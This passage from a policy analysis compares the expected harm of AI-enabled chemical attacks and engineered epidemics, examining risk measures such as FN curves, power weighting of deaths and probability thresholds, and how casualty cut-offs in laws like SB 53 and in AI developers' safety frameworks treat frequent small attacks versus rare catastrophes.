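A fair comparison has to count surviving victims for both kinds of attack or for neither. Past chemical attacks injured about 25 people for each one they killed, so 124 added deaths would come with about 3,100 injuries. Comparing the total of about 3,200 deaths and injuries with 12,000 biological deaths lowers the ratio from 97 to less than four, but it leaves out the many people who fall ill in an epidemic and survive.

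Converting deaths into money does not solve this problem. Righetti values each death at about 8.75 million dollars, so 12,000 deaths a year come to roughly 100 billion dollars. At the same rate, 124 chemical deaths come to about 1.1 billion, and the ratio is unchanged. He leaves out illness, lost schooling and most of the economic damage from an epidemic. An analyst who added these to the biological total would also have to add medical care and evacuations to the chemical total.

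### Government attempts at a common scale

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tried to compare the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks on one scale. According to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011), a report by Congress's auditors, DHS had produced seven terrorism risk assessments since 2004. The first, in 2006, covered biological attacks, and a later, integrated one covered all four kinds of weapon. In these assessments, DHS compared the risks from different agents by considering the threat, the country's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack.

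DHS also produced 17 "material threat assessments". Each estimated how many people could be exposed to a particular agent or class of agents in a plausible, high-consequence attack. DHS used these estimates to decide which agents posed a threat to national security, and the health department then had to decide which of those agents called for drugs, vaccines or other medical countermeasures. The government had a tool for weighing likelihood against consequences, but it relied on severe scenarios for an important decision about how to prepare.

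GAO also found that DHS had no written procedures for either kind of assessment. Officials said that cooperation between departments had relied on personal relationships. Two assessments can be compared on a common scale only if the people who make them use the same definitions, and without written procedures, those definitions may change when staff do.

#### Frequency times impact, in secret

The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a working draft of a federal comparison of many kinds of disasters, took estimates of likelihood, deaths, injuries and economic loss from the 2011 version of the integrated assessment. It defined risk as frequency multiplied by impact, which is the same calculation as expected harm, and did not count failed plots in the frequency.

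The results of the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* are classified, so the public cannot see whether chemical or biological attacks ranked higher. The ranking would also be hard to interpret because smallpox and anthrax are in the same biological category, which would hide how much of the total came from epidemics. Attacks on the food supply form a separate category that combines chemical and biological agents, so part of that category would have to be added to each total.

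The definitions cover only attacks on people in the United States. An epidemic that an attacker started in another country could still kill many Americans, but it would not count. Few chemical attacks abroad would do the same, so this rule probably makes biological risk look smaller relative to chemical risk.

#### The criticism of the 2006 assessment

The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) examined the first biological assessment and found "mathematical and statistical mistakes that have corrupted results". It also criticised the models for being far more detailed than the data justified. The full explanation is in its chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*.

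The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by expected deaths. It divided an attack into 17 stages, from the decision to attack through to detection, and multiplied the probabilities along each path. One agent had almost 193,000 paths. A typical path might have a probability of one in ten billion and lead to tens of thousands of deaths, so it would contribute only a few millionths of an expected death. The ranking depended on adding up these tiny amounts, each based on expert judgement.

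DHS then divided all the results by an undisclosed constant so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to one. Readers could see that one agent was riskier than another, but they could not work out the expected deaths from either. The committee noted that if defences cut the deaths from every biological agent to a third, none of the published results would change. This kind of scale can't be used to compare biological attacks with chemical ones, because that requires actual numbers of deaths.

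The committee also found an error in the treatment of repeated attacks. If each further attack succeeds with probability *p* until one fails, the expected number of successful attacks after a first success, including the first, is:

1 ÷ (1 − p)

When *p* is 0.9, the correct answer is 10, but the original formula gave 1.25 and a corrected version gave 91. DHS multiplied the deaths from one attack by the formula's result, so any error in that result changed the total by the same factor. The committee chose 0.9 as an illustration and did not claim that the assessment used it.

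Another objection was that the model gave each of the attackers' choices a fixed probability, as the original method did for equipment failures in nuclear power stations. Real attackers can see how a country defends itself and change their plans, so a model with fixed probabilities can't show whether better protection against biological attacks would lead some of them to use chemicals instead.

The National Academies chapter also supports comparing means. DHS had asked experts for a range of values for each probability, then run the model 500 times for each agent with values drawn from those ranges. The committee showed that the mean of each range was enough to calculate the distribution of deaths, so the extra runs added complexity without changing the answer. The extra runs would still be useful for showing how uncertain an estimate is.

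The council's final report said that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults. DHS objected that this was too severe, pointing out that an interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete", a description DHS accepted. The criticism applies to the 2006 version, and the integrated assessment of 2011 may have corrected some of the faults. Outsiders cannot check this from the results, which are secret.

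#### The British risk matrix

The UK's public National Risk Register places risks on a grid of likelihood and impact. Righetti plotted his own estimates on a grid adapted from the 2025 edition, and concluded that AI that passed his tests would move epidemic attacks by lone attackers into a more worrying category.

A grid like this shows frequency and severity separately, which helps officials see whether a risk is common and limited or rare and severe. It is much less useful for comparing expected harm, because the highest impact category includes everything above a certain level. An attack that kills thousands and an epidemic that kills millions can end up in the same row. If they were equally likely, they would also share a square, even though the epidemic could have hundreds of times the expected deaths.

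## Deciding how much extra weight the worst outcomes get

On most estimates, epidemics have a far higher expected death toll than chemical attacks, but other common measures of risk can rank chemical attacks higher. Choosing a measure is partly a value judgment about whether a million deaths in one epidemic are worse than a million deaths in separate attacks, equally bad, or less bad.

### The same two risks, summed up in different ways

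Suppose AI adds an average of 17.7 chemical attacks a year that each kill seven people, or 124 deaths a year. Suppose it also adds a 0.9 percent yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 1.33 million, or 12,000 expected deaths a year. The chemical total matches the high baseline with a fivefold increase, and the epidemic total matches Righetti's scenario. The table assumes that chemical attacks are independent of one another.

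| Measure | Chemical attacks | Epidemics |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 124 | 12,000 |
| Deaths in a typical (median) year | 126 | 0 |
| Chance of 100 or more deaths in a year | 77% | 0.9% |
| Chance of 10,000 or more deaths in a year | Almost none | 0.9% |
| Average deaths in the worst 1% of years | About 210 | 1.2 million |

A typical year has no epidemic, so anyone who judges by typical years will rank chemical attacks first. If the chance of an epidemic is 1 percent a year, there is a 90 percent chance of none in ten years, and a minister or a company board would most likely see only chemical deaths. Over a century, the chance of at least one epidemic is 63 percent, so a typical century includes one. A ranking based on typical periods therefore depends on the length of the period, even though the danger in each year is the same.

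If attacks are ranked by their chance of exceeding a given death toll, the ranking depends on the toll chosen. Chemical attacks rank first at 100 deaths and epidemics at 10,000. At either threshold, this measure also treats an epidemic that kills 20,000 people the same as one that kills 20 million.

The average of the worst 1 percent of years takes the size of an epidemic into account. It is slightly below 1.33 million because a tenth of those years have no epidemic. Value at risk, a similar measure used by banks, is the loss they expect to exceed in only 1 percent of years. It works badly here because it would jump from zero to 1.33 million if the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.9 to 1.1 percent.

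The chemical figure for the worst years is too low because real attacks cluster in wars and the example leaves out very large attacks. Adding a 1 percent yearly chance of a chemical attack that kills 5,000 people would raise the figure to about 5,100. The epidemic figure would still be more than 200 times as high.

### Frequency-number curves

Safety engineers often draw a frequency-number curve, or FN curve, instead of choosing a single summary. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows the frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people, both on logarithmic scales. The regulator draws a limit line and judges a plant too dangerous if its curve rises above that line.

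TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an engineering textbook chapter, defines the line by its height at one death (*C*), its slope (*α*), and any cut-offs in probability or deaths. Without the cut-offs, the formula is:

highest allowed frequency of N or more deaths = C ÷ N^α

With a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare. Engineers call this line risk neutral. The Netherlands uses a slope of 2 for industrial installations, with *C* at one in 1,000 a year, according to *Flood risk evaluation*, another textbook chapter. An accident that kills ten times as many people then has to be a hundred times as rare.

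| Deaths | Highest yearly frequency, slope 1 | Highest yearly frequency, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

The slope-1 limit is exactly "risk neutral" only for plants with one possible size of accident. Such a plant causes *C* expected deaths a year if it is at the limit, however large the accident is. A plant that is at the limit for every toll from 1 to 1,000 causes about 7.5 times as many, because the expected deaths from accidents of different sizes add up. The limit does not reflect this difference because a plant passes or fails based only on the worst point of its curve.

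Countries also set limits that differ by a factor of more than 100. *Societal risk criteria*, a paper from the safety consultancy TÜV Rheinland, questions the merits of the Dutch limit because it is so restrictive. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, a review of how people and regulators treat disasters, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) object that such limits lack a good theoretical basis.

An analyst can borrow the slope of these lines, which reflects how much worse a regulator considers a larger accident. But no regulator designed the lines for terrorism, and a limit for one plant can't be used to decide how much risk from attacks a country should accept.

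Another rule that Rheinberger and Treich describe starts with expected deaths and adds a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how much deaths vary from year to year. With a multiple of two, the chemical total in the example rises from 124 to about 180, and the epidemic total rises from 12,000 to about 264,000. The epidemic total goes from 97 times the chemical total to about 1,400 times.

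### Weighting deaths by a power

One can apply the same idea to the whole sum by raising the deaths in each attack to a power *a* before multiplying by frequency:

weighted harm = (frequency₁ × deaths₁^a) + (frequency₂ × deaths₂^a) + …

When *a* is 1, this is ordinary expected deaths. If *a* is above 1, large events get more than proportional weight, and if it is below 1, they get less. The table uses seven deaths per chemical attack and 1.33 million per epidemic, and rounds the starting ratio of 97 up to 100.

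| Power *a* | How much worse ten times as many deaths counts | Epidemic harm divided by chemical harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 4.2 times | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 9 |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 |
| 1.2 | 16 times | 1,140 |
| 2 | 100 times | 19 million |

Small changes in *a* matter so much because an epidemic in this example kills about 190,000 times as many people as a chemical attack. At *a* = 1.2, the ratio grows by a factor of 190,000^0.2, or about 11. Preventing one expected death from an epidemic would then count as much as preventing about 11 from chemical attacks. The Dutch slope corresponds to *a* = 2, which would leave almost no reason to spend anything on chemical risk.

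The power at which the two risks are equal depends on the starting ratio. If there is a 10 percent chance that AI reaches the capability in Righetti's scenario, the ratio falls to about 10, and the two risks are equal near *a* = 0.81. In the harshest version of the sceptics' case, AI adds 50 biological deaths and 124 chemical deaths a year, and an epidemic kills 400,000 people. Chemical attacks are then the larger risk at *a* = 1, but epidemics become the larger risk once *a* passes about 1.08.

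Using an average for each kind of attack also introduces an error. Suppose nine chemical attacks kill nobody and a tenth kills 70 people. The average is seven deaths, and 7^0.8 is about 4.7. But if we apply the power to each attack first and then take the average, the result is only 3.0. The table therefore gives chemical attacks too much weight when *a* is below 1, and the true point of equality is probably somewhat lower than 0.62. (Epidemics vary in size too, but chemical attacks, most of which kill nobody, are affected more.)

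### Is one large event worse than many small ones?

Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as a preference for deaths to be less concentrated when the expected number stays the same. They illustrate it with an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which three problems each have 200 expected deaths. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third will certainly kill 200. Sunstein would address the first problem before the others, because losing two-thirds of the American population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people.

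#### Collapse and irreversibility

His view is easy to defend if a very large epidemic does damage that small attacks do not. Full hospitals turn away people with treatable illnesses, and sick workers cannot keep food and power supplies going. Some societies might never recover. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite the Western Abenaki, a Native American people who lost 98 percent of their population after exposure to European diseases.

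However, these are additional harms, so an analyst can estimate them directly and leave *a* at 1. If an epidemic kills 1.33 million people and another 400,000 die because hospitals are full, expected deaths rise by 30 percent. Indirect harm would justify *a* = 1.2 only if it were as bad as about 14 million more deaths. That may be reasonable for an epidemic that causes a government to collapse, but it seems far too high for most outbreaks of this size. A weight chosen to represent collapse would also count some deaths twice if the toll already included people who died for lack of care.

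#### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that without extinction, ten billion people would be alive at any time for the next 1.6 million years, which comes to 1.6 × 10^16 years of life. At their lowest estimate of the yearly risk of extinction, 1.6 in 100 million, the expected loss is 256 million years of life a year. They count 50 years of life lost per death, so the 12,000 expected deaths from epidemics amount to a loss of only 600,000 years.

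Anyone who accepts this calculation doesn't need a power weight, because the small chance of extinction already outweighs everything else. But the result depends heavily on how much future lives count. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found that discounting the future by 1 to 5 percent a year cuts the benefit of preventing extinction by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Applying that to their lowest estimate would leave a loss of about 2,600 to 256,000 life-years annually, less than the loss from ordinary epidemics. They give philosophical reasons against discounting future lives, but also say that most policymakers answer mainly to people alive now and in the near future.

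The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner instead raised the value of each life to reflect the horror of extinction. He used 28 million dollars a life, while the US Environmental Protection Agency was using about 8 million when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. If the whole difference is a premium for horror, 12 billion deaths count 3.5 times as much as they would in separate small accidents. That corresponds to *a* = 1.05, which would raise the ratio of 100 only to about 190. Even a substantial premium for extinction therefore gives the worst outcomes much less extra weight than the Dutch slope does.

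#### Equal value for each life

The main argument against extra weight is that each person's life matters equally, however many others die in the same event. Someone killed in a chemical attack with six others loses as much as someone killed in an epidemic, and it is hard to tell the first person's family that their relative's death counts one-eleventh as much as the other. Standard cost-benefit analysis follows this principle, since it multiplies expected deaths by a fixed value per life.

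Trying to avoid catastrophes can also conflict with fairness. Rheinberger and Treich use an example in which a coin toss decides which of two people will die:

- In the first case, both die or both live.
- In the second, exactly one dies, and each has an even chance.
- In the third, exactly one dies, and everyone knows in advance who it will be.

All three cases have one expected death. A catastrophe-averse planner who looks only at the number of deaths prefers the second and third cases to the first, but has no reason to prefer the second to the third. Yet most people would surely think it worse to single out one person. Some people would prefer the first case, because neither person would have to live without the other. For this reason, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that if one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which, a family of four should all take the same plane.

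#### What people say they want

*Flood risk evaluation* attributes the steep Dutch slope to the public's aversion to large numbers of deaths. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said something similar in 1975. But when researchers ask people to choose between risks, most studies find the reverse. Of the 19 sets of results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show that people prefer the risk whose deaths are more concentrated, 3 show catastrophe aversion, and 3 are mixed.

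In one of these studies, researchers asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20 percent agreed, and 67 percent thought separate accidents were worse. In a study of road accidents, Rheinberger estimated a power of 0.84. Using that power to compare epidemics with chemical attacks would reduce the ratio from 100 to about 14.

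There are good reasons not to use that figure. The study concerned one to six road deaths a year, and most of the others involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are weak evidence about attitudes to millions of deaths. People's choices can also depend on wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72 percent chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but 78 percent chose the gamble when they were described as deaths. The type of danger may matter too. A study of nuclear accidents found catastrophe aversion, and a deliberate epidemic probably seems more like a nuclear accident than a car crash.

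The surveys may also measure the limits of people's feelings rather than their values. Psychologists have found that people become less sensitive to each extra death as the total rises, an effect called psychophysical numbing. Someone who feels roughly as bad about 100,000 deaths as about 90,000 probably doesn't believe the other 10,000 people are worthless. The surveys undermine the claim that the public demands a steep slope, but they don't show that governments should choose a power below 1.

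### When the sum has no limit

Giving the worst outcomes extra weight can make expected harm infinite. The best-known argument for this is the economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", published in 2009 in work on climate change. It concerns risks with fat tails, where the probability of a disaster falls too slowly with its size to offset the greater harm. We have only limited evidence about how the climate behaves, so we cannot rule out extreme changes. In Weitzman's model, losses also grow without limit as people approach having nothing left. The expected loss is then infinite, and Weitzman argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot handle such a risk.

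Something similar can happen when we count deaths. Suppose the share of attacks that kill at least *x* people is *x*^(−*b*), with no maximum. The weighted average is finite only if *a* is less than *b*. When *b* is 1.1, attacks kill 11 people on average, but the weighted average at *a* = 1.2 is infinite. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's curve has *b* = 0.5, so even *a* = 0.8 gives an infinite result.

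An attack cannot kill more people than are alive, and capping deaths at that number makes the average finite. On this curve, though, the average still depends heavily on the cap. Righetti's lognormal curve has a finite average at any power even without a cap, because its tail falls fast enough.

Millner (2013), in *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks*, concluded that some of the main criticisms of the theorem were formally correct but applied only to Weitzman's original model, and that extending the model could answer them. He found the criticisms about how society should value a catastrophe stronger. But he also showed that assuming a limit on how bad a catastrophe can be for each person does not always solve the problem, because some ways of adding up people's welfare still make the catastrophe infinitely bad for society.

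### Whether to ignore very small probabilities

Another way to keep the worst outcomes from dominating the comparison is to ignore outcomes that are unlikely enough. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He argues that otherwise someone who maximises expected value can needlessly end up poor by paying for tiny chances of enormous gains. One of his examples is the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, but the player will most likely win very little.

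*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) takes the opposite view. Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean the claim that any chance of a good outcome, however small, can be better than a certain benefit if the outcome is good enough. Wilkinson thinks the claim sounds absurd but the alternatives are worse.

One of his arguments starts with saving one life for certain. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better, and saving vastly more with a slightly lower probability seems better again. If each step in a long series of such steps is an improvement, the last option is better than the first, even though it has only a tiny chance of saving anyone. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay, illustrates the same argument with a devil who repeatedly offers a dying person ten times as many years of life for a slightly higher risk of immediate death. After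 50,000 trades, the chance of survival is below one in 10^21.

Someone who wants to avoid this conclusion can refuse one of the trades, but must then accept that at some point no gain, however large, can make up for a tiny loss of probability. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that we have to accept either this, or fanaticism, or the possibility that A is better than B and B is better than C without A being better than C. Wilkinson admits that refusing a trade may seem a minor drawback if it avoids the conclusion.

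Wilkinson puts more weight on another argument, that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on events they cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. *Tiny probabilities of great value* replies that if the principle behind this argument covers gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, it contradicts another principle he relies on, that improving a gamble's outcomes makes the gamble better. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* adds that fanaticism would have us spend all our effort on tiny chances of infinite value.

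Monton also argues that maximising expected value works well only over many repeated gambles, and that each of us has one short life. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so their gains and losses average out even if no single person's do. This reply seems less convincing for epidemics, because an attack that happens once in several hundred years gives even a whole civilisation few chances for gains and losses to average out.

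#### Where to draw the line

Ignoring small probabilities requires a threshold, and whether a risk falls below it can depend on how one divides up the risk. A 1 percent chance a year is about one in 36,500 a day. If the threshold is one in 10,000, the yearly risk counts but the daily risk does not, although they describe the same danger. Barrington (2022) makes this objection in general terms in *Deontological decision theory*. A developer could similarly ignore the risk from all of its models by assessing each one separately.

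A threshold also raises the break-even point, which was a yearly chance of one in 20,000 for an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. If the threshold is one in 10,000, a chance of one in 15,000 counts as zero, so chemical attacks rank first even though they add 124 expected deaths and the epidemic adds 167.

*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen, 2024) shows that people who ignore small probabilities may accept a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off. *An epistemic defense of rounding down*, a paper by the think tank Rethink Priorities, offers a more modest reason for ignoring them. It points out that our evidence is often too coarse to give very unlikely outcomes any definite probability, and that rounding to zero is then sometimes reasonable.

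This reason applies much better to extinction than to epidemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest estimate of extinction risk is about one in 60 million a year, and it rests partly on a guess. Probabilities that small can hardly affect the comparison if we count only people alive today. Even an attack that killed all eight billion of them would need a yearly chance of about one in 65 million to match 124 chemical deaths. Fanaticism therefore matters here mainly to people who also count future generations.

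### A chance somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percent

A yearly chance of 0.1 to 1 percent is larger than what philosophers mean by a tiny chance. Wilkinson cites studies in which people treated a 1 percent chance of permanent harm from an operation as no risk, or would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. He calls this clearly foolish. Monton's proposal could justify ignoring a 0.1 percent chance only if its threshold were high enough to also rule out a good deal of ordinary safety work.

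Nobody knows where in this range the true chance lies, which is the harder problem. The next table again uses the assumed figures of 1.33 million deaths in an epidemic and 124 added deaths a year from chemical attacks.

| | Yearly chance of 0.1% | Yearly chance of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no epidemic in ten years | 99% | 90% |
| Expected deaths from epidemics a year | 1,330 | 13,300 |
| Average deaths from epidemics in the worst 1% of years | 133,000 | 1.33 million |
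| Epidemic harm divided by chemical harm, *a* = 0.8 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Epidemic harm divided by chemical harm, *a* = 1 | 11 | 107 |
| Epidemic harm divided by chemical harm, *a* = 1.2 | 120 | 1,220 |

When *a* is 1 or more, epidemics rank first throughout the range, so the uncertainty affects the size of the gap but not the ranking. A planner who used typical years would rank chemical attacks first at either end of the range. The uncertainty could change the ranking only for someone who gives large events less than proportional weight, since at *a* = 0.8 the two risks are nearly equal if the chance is 0.1 percent.

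If both ends of the range are equally likely, even that person can decide by using the average of the two, 0.55 percent, because weighted harm is proportional to frequency. Epidemics then have about five times the weighted harm of chemical attacks at *a* = 0.8.

Some people are unwilling to average probabilities they know so little about. A cautious planner might use 1 percent, which nearly doubles expected deaths compared with using the average. Rheinberger and Treich note, however, that when losses are unlikely, people in experiments often prefer the option whose odds are unknown.

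Waiting for more evidence would not soon settle which probability is right. If 0.1 and 1 percent a year start out equally likely, ten years without an epidemic lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50 to 48 percent. After a hundred years without one, it would still be 29 percent, and the weighted average of the two figures would be about 0.36 percent a year.

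## Casualty cut-offs in laws and AI developers' safety frameworks

Laws and company policies on AI rarely weigh frequency against severity explicitly. Many set a casualty cut-off, a number of deaths (or deaths and serious injuries together) in one event above which a risk counts as severe or catastrophic. A cut-off in the tens includes the worst chemical attacks on record, but one in the thousands excludes almost all chemical attacks, however often they happen.

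AI developers write policies, usually called safety frameworks, that describe how they will look for dangerous capabilities in their models and what they will do if they find any. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviews all twelve. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but laws increasingly rely on them.

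### From 50 casualties to thousands

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have the lowest numerical cut-offs. Anterola and colleagues summarise both as requiring companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, meaning risks of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage. California's billion-dollar figure applies to a single incident, not a year's total, and the natural reading of its casualty figure is the same.

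SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to a million dollars for each violation of it. However, the law penalises developers only for breaking their own frameworks, not for missing a shared standard. California therefore uses the cut-off of 50 casualties to define a catastrophe, but the strictness of the safeguards depends largely on what each company wrote. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management.

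xAI's framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, draws the line at "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages". This covers weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. The number is twice California's, and the real difference is larger because injuries don't count.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher cut-off. It defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An earlier version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had the same economic figure but referred only to the severe harm or death of "many individuals". OpenAI replaced it in April 2025, promising in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most. The definition may change again. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its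 safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after a new model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safeguards deal with many smaller harms. But a cut-off doesn't make attention proportional to magnitude. If attention were proportional, an attack that kills two million people would get ten thousand times as much as one that kills 200. A cut-off in the thousands excludes the smaller attack from the definition and gives the larger one the same status as an attack that kills 5,000.

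An attack could also reach xAI's economic threshold more easily than OpenAI's. At the 8.75 million dollars per death that Righetti uses, xAI's threshold of a hundred deaths is equivalent to about 875 million dollars, close to its economic threshold of a billion. If OpenAI's "thousands" of deaths means 2,000 to 9,000, the equivalent is about 18 to 79 billion dollars, far below its economic threshold of hundreds of billions. A chemical attack that killed few people but closed a city centre for months might therefore meet xAI's economic threshold, but would almost certainly not meet OpenAI's.

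### Frameworks that use words instead

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives no casualty figure. A model reaches the framework's main level for CBRN weapons if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means beyond the harm expected in a world without generative AI.

Under Google's wording, many small chemical attacks could together reach a "severe scale" if "expected harm" means frequency times severity, but not if "severe scale" describes a single attack. Google defines neither "severe" nor "expected harm", so outsiders can't tell which reading its staff use.

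In April 2026 Google added a lower level for models that create a material risk of CBRN attacks with "significant but not severe harm". Most plausible chemical attacks seem to belong at this level, which has lighter requirements. Google reviews the remaining risk before releasing a model at either level, but only the higher one requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The higher level also has a recommended standard of protection against model theft.

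Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also revised in April 2026, starts from a list of catastrophic outcomes. To be included, an outcome has to meet four criteria:

- It is plausible, so that Meta can trace how it would come about and simulate at least part of it.
- It is catastrophic, with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects.
- It is "net new", which means that nobody could bring it about at that scale, with those attackers or at that cost, without general-purpose AI.
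- It is instantaneous or irremediable.

The third criterion could exclude much of the harm that AI might add through chemical attacks. Terrorists already carry out about seven a year, so one or two more of the same kind would not be new. They would count only if AI put them within reach of less skilled people or made them much cheaper. The fourth criterion could also exclude small attacks spread over a year, since Meta says it uses other processes to handle harms that unfold gradually.

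Yet the first chemical and biological outcome on Meta's list is surprisingly modest, covering the spread of known "medium-impact" weapons of either kind to people with low or moderate skill. It describes how many people gain an ability, not how many die in one event, and comes closer to counting frequency than any of the numerical cut-offs. It is unclear how this outcome fits with the requirement for devastating effects.

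Anthropic has two thresholds, which Anterola and colleagues quote from its April 2026 documents. CB-1 covers AI that gives people with basic technical backgrounds significant help in making and using chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 covers more capable attackers, such as teams with moderate resources and expert support, and damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

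No realistic chemical attack could kill far more people than the millions who died from COVID-19, so although CB-2 names chemical weapons, in practice it can only apply to biological ones. CB-1 could apply to both, but it doesn't define how many deaths are catastrophic. In one model's safety report, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. It also wrote that, taken literally, many existing models already give significant help of the kind CB-2 describes, and that it would probably revise the text.

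### Which past attacks would count

The table applies these cut-offs to the largest non-state chemical attacks in the databases.

| Source | What has to happen | Recorded chemical attacks that pass |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Uganda in 2000 (200 deaths), two others with 65 and 60 deaths, Tokyo in 1995, perhaps Matsumoto in 1994 |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths | Uganda only |
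| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured | None, unless thousands of the injured in Tokyo were gravely hurt |
| Google, main level | Harm at "severe" scale | Cannot be determined |
| Google, lower level | "Significant but not severe" harm | Probably the attacks in the first row |
| Meta | "Medium-impact" or "high-impact" weapons | Cannot be determined |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Catastrophic" damage | Cannot be determined |
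| Anthropic, CB-2 | Damage far beyond COVID-19 | None |

Whether the Tokyo attack meets a cut-off depends largely on its injuries. It killed 13 or 14 people, far below any of the numerical cut-offs. But it injured about 5,500, and if just one in a hundred of them had serious injuries, the attack would meet the cut-offs in California's and New York's laws. It would not meet xAI's, which counts only deaths. More than a third of the injured would have to have been gravely hurt to reach even 2,000 under OpenAI's cut-off, and most of them probably had mild symptoms.

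Some of the other entries are doubtful too. Without the Uganda killings, which may not belong in the count, no recorded non-state attack would exceed xAI's cut-off. The tolls of 65 and 60 come from a paper by Castro-Delgado and colleagues that has several errors, and they may include people killed by bombs or in attacks by states. The clearest chemical events with thousands of casualties are the German army's chlorine attack of 1915 and the accident at Bhopal.

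No recorded biological attack by a non-state group would pass OpenAI's cut-off either, since the anthrax letters killed five people. The frameworks still cover biological risk because they are about what could happen. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the bottom of Righetti's range, would pass every numerical cut-off. A chemical attack would pass OpenAI's cut-off only if it were far worse than any a non-state group has carried out.

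### Small attacks never add up

Each cut-off applies to a single event, so the number of events doesn't affect whether it is met. The next table uses invented frequencies and assumes that nobody is seriously injured.

| Pattern of attacks | Expected deaths a year | Cut-offs passed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 attacks a year, two deaths each | 120 | None |
| One attack a decade, 60 deaths | 6 | SB 53 and RAISE |
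| One attack a century, 200 deaths | 2 | SB 53, RAISE and xAI |
| One attack every 300 years, 5,000 deaths | 17 | SB 53, RAISE, xAI and OpenAI |

The first pattern kills about five times as many people as the other three together, and it is the only one that no cut-off covers.

Cut-offs also count every event above them equally, however many people die, which can rank chemical attacks above epidemics. If all five attacks in the first row of the previous table count, chemical attacks have passed California's cut-off about once a decade, or roughly 10 percent a year. Righetti puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.15 percent without future AI and 1.05 percent with it. Ranking risks by their chance of passing California's cut-off would therefore put chemical attacks well ahead, although epidemics have far more expected deaths. Chemical attacks also rank first at xAI's cut-off, which one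 attack has passed in 52 years, or about 2 percent a year. Raising the cut-off from a hundred deaths to a few thousand probably puts epidemics first, since no chemical attack on record has passed OpenAI's cut-off.

Anterola and colleagues found the same gap between single events and yearly totals in cyberattacks. On their central assumptions, public access to the most capable models adds about 68 billion dollars of harm a year, about 73 percent of it from common crimes such as phishing and ordinary malware. The total is 68 times California's billion-dollar threshold, yet most of these crimes individually cause far less than a billion dollars of harm. The inputs are the researchers' own illustrative judgements, so the exact total matters less than the pattern of many small harms adding up to a large one. Chemical attacks show the same pattern on a much smaller scale.

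Developers can count many small harms together as one catastrophe, as Meta does for scams but not for poisonings. One of the catastrophic outcomes Meta lists is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through fraud, extortion and scams carried out in great numbers. A single scam is rarely a catastrophe, so this outcome only makes sense as a total over many victims.

A similar problem arises when several developers each add a little risk. Google may judge that releasing a model adds little danger if other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. If every company reasons this way, each can call its own contribution small while the number of attacks keeps rising.

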